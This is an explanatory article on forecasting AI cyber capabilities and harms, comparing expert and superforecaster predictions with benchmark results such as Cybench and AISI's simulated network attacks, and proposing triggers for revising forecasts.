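Questions about rare disasters are poor tests of forecasting skill, because anyone who answers 0% to all of them has a perfect record until the first disaster. Forecasters can learn faster from questions about events that could easily go either way, such as whether an open-weight model will complete a particular cyber range by June, or about quantities, such as how many entries the US government will add to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

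### The 2026 panel on major harm from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median probability that the event occurs at all gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though a product of medians is only an approximation.

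Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into a critical infrastructure system. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The published results give no separate probability for cyberattacks, so 62% is only an upper limit on the median expert's figure for them. That figure could be much lower, even though many forecasters mentioned cyberattacks. To meet the financial threshold, a single cybercrime event would have to cost almost five times as much as all the cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025.

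The institute does not appear to have published a study devoted to AI and cybersecurity. Its chief executive wrote in the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the institute had completed private research on the subject and would publish some of it soon.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts of AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute's best evidence on accuracy comes from a tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. Four of those were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

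| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But both expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

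Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the evidence didn't show that the median beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

This evidence isn't about hacking, but it suggests comparing any expert forecast with a simple extrapolation. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. If AI progresses rapidly, the institute's median expert expects losses of $70 billion that year, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more. That median forecast is below the existing trend, so it isn't a worst case, although the experts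 may be right that growth will slow.

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI describes included cyber questions. Its 421 respondents were mostly people early in their careers who expected very fast AI progress. When they answered, the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%, their largest miss on the survey's five benchmarks. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, which it did.

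The few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts give some idea of what went wrong. Some thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because high scores would attract scrutiny.

Experts can also misjudge what AI can already do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that existing models already matched the team. Testing current models before sending out a survey about hacking would be an easy way to prevent a similar mistake.

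### Four dated forecasts

Four predictions about AI's cyber abilities are old enough to compare with events. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) projected benchmark scores. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) made cyber projections for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Anthropic estimated its lead over rivals, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. The experts surveyed by Potter and colleagues predicted dates for automated attacks.

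| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Cybench scores in January 2026 of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with better ones | Best score of 82% at the end of 2025 |
| Dean, April 2025 | The best model inside any company scores 80% on Cybench in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026 | Best published score of 82% at the end of 2025, and 100% in April 2026 |
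| Anthropic, April 2026 | A rival releases a similar model in 6 to 18 months | GPT-5.5 came close on one test within a month |
| Survey by Potter and colleagues, 2025 | On average, AI automates eight kinds of attack slightly later than "in the next two years" | A model completed a whole simulated attack in April 2026 |

Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores in two steps. They extrapolated a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into Cybench scores. When they tested the method on older results from other benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Their 66% forecast was 16 points below the 82% result. The two figures are reasonably comparable because the forecast was for the best published scores. Their 55% forecast is not comparable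 with the result because it assumed a basic scaffold and at most 2 million tokens.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, since their method did not account for gains from letting models compute for longer. They expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Mythos Preview reached 90% at the start of that interval.

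The same method was too optimistic about software engineering. It forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best models scored about 81%. The 421 survey respondents' forecasts were also too high on software, by 7 points, and too low on hacking, by 20 points. One likely reason is that AI companies had already worked hard on their software scores. Pimpale and colleagues noted that people had put far less effort into improving results on Cybench, which left more room for easy gains.

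In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress that the latest models' cyber abilities were on trend and "should not have come as a surprise", citing the software forecast. But the Cybench forecast in the same paper as that forecast was well below the actual result, and both AISI and Epoch AI found Mythos Preview above the trend on cyber tests. The number of real flaws found by AI systems has grown steadily since 2024, which is better evidence for Meserole's argument.

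**The AI 2027 forecast.** Dean's prediction of 80% was for unreleased models given ten attempts at each puzzle, at no more than the cost of human labour, so outsiders can't check it. It is close to the published score of 82%, but the best internal model would probably have scored higher than that under those conditions, so the forecast was, if anything, slightly low. The prediction of 100% was about eight months late.

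Dean also projected a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would need. The projection rises from 50 minutes in December 2025 to 5 hours in December 2026, a doubling time of 4.6 months. AISI later estimated a similar doubling time of 4.7 months. The horizons themselves aren't comparable, because AISI uses the time a single expert would need and requires 80% success.

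The scenario's most unusual claim is still untested. In Dean's scenario, the horizon reaches 200,000 hours by December 2027, which would require it to double every 24 days, because AI has by then taken over most AI research. If a forecast matches events for two years because it follows the ordinary trend, that is little evidence that it will be right once it departs from the trend.

**Anthropic's lead.** On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported nearly equal results for GPT-5.5 on its simulated attack on a corporate network, but that comparison used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. A fairer date for when rivals caught up is probably July, still only three months after the announcement, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the same network. Rivals may have needed longer to catch up at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clearer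 lead. The estimate can't be scored properly because it didn't define how close counted as "similar". It still mattered because defenders with early access were counting on that lead time.

The network in the survey questions is similar enough to AISI's simulated company for a rough comparison. On that evidence, respondents who answered "in the next two years" were right, and those who chose later dates were too cautious. But the survey didn't specify how often the AI had to succeed or whether anyone was defending the network. If the AI must succeed against an alert security team, we don't yet know which forecasts were right. There is even less evidence for judging the forecasts about defensive activities, such as deploying patches.

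All four forecasts were about capability, and most underestimated how fast it would improve. They aren't independent tests, because the same burst of progress between early 2025 and spring 2026 determined all four outcomes. Forecasts of harm have not shown the same pattern. The officials who planned for the PHP emergency overestimated how quickly attackers would move, and the attack in the RAND question did not happen. A forecaster who responds to the benchmark record by raising every probability could easily become less accurate.

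### How quickly evidence goes out of date

If the time horizon doubles every D months, a test of models that are m months old understates the current horizon by a factor of:

2^(m/D)

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, evidence that is eight months old is too low by a factor of about 3.25:

2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.25

If the old test found a horizon of two hours, the best current models should have a horizon of about six and a half hours. The horizon would have grown by a factor of 2 if the doubling time were 8 months, and by a factor of 6.8 if it were 2.9 months, the rate that AISI's larger token budget might imply. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of a factor of two should replace test results after one doubling time, or roughly every five months.

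The age to use is that of the newest model in the test, not that of the paper.

The 3.25 correction applies only to the time horizon, not to break-ins or losses. In SaferAI's pilot, when the hardest puzzle that AI could solve became almost six times longer, the average estimate of a gang's chance of success rose only from 36% to 48%.

Claims that no AI can do something need checking most often. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites an NCSC report from 30 March 2026 on a simulated attack on a company. The best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months, at about £65 per attempt, but none had finished it. Mythos Preview completed an attack of this kind the following month. The formula would not have predicted this, since it adds only about 16% to the horizon each month. The partial score was a warning, because a model that completes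 more than half of a test may be close to finishing it.

The same caution applies to the statement by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026 that nobody had reported a complete real-world cyberattack by a general-purpose AI system. Anyone who repeats it in December needs to search again for such reports. But a confirmed case of criminals using AI for a particular step remains true.

### When to revise a forecast

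Forecasters can decide in advance what would make them revise their forecasts. This protects them from ignoring inconvenient results or overreacting to headlines. The thresholds in this table are suggestions.

| Trigger | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A model completes a cyber range that no model had completed | The starting point of the projection, and the doubling time if the next two leading models are also above the line |
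| An open-weight model matches a closed one that had raised concern | The number of attackers who have the ability |
| Testers change the token budget, scaffold or scoring rule | The whole trend, after rerunning older models |
| A government confirms that AI helped attackers disrupt critical infrastructure | The probability of further attacks, and the estimated harm from each |
| The typical time from patch to exploit, or from patch to installation, halves | The estimate of how long organisations are exposed |
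| A source changes its definitions or stops publishing | The question itself |
| Five months pass without any of these | Every estimate based on a test of older models |

A forecaster predicting a quantity can publish an 80% range and investigate whenever the result falls outside it, which should happen about one time in five. If it happens half the time, the ranges are too narrow, and the forecaster should widen them as well as move the central estimate.

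The best triggers are results that would differ between two views of the future. Dean's hacking horizon grows almost fivefold, from 5 hours in December 2026 to 24 hours in April 2027. At a steady doubling time of 4.7 months, it would grow only 1.8-fold, to 9 hours. AISI could check the growth rate with its own tasks, if it has enough long ones by then. Growth close to either rate would be a good reason to move towards the corresponding view.
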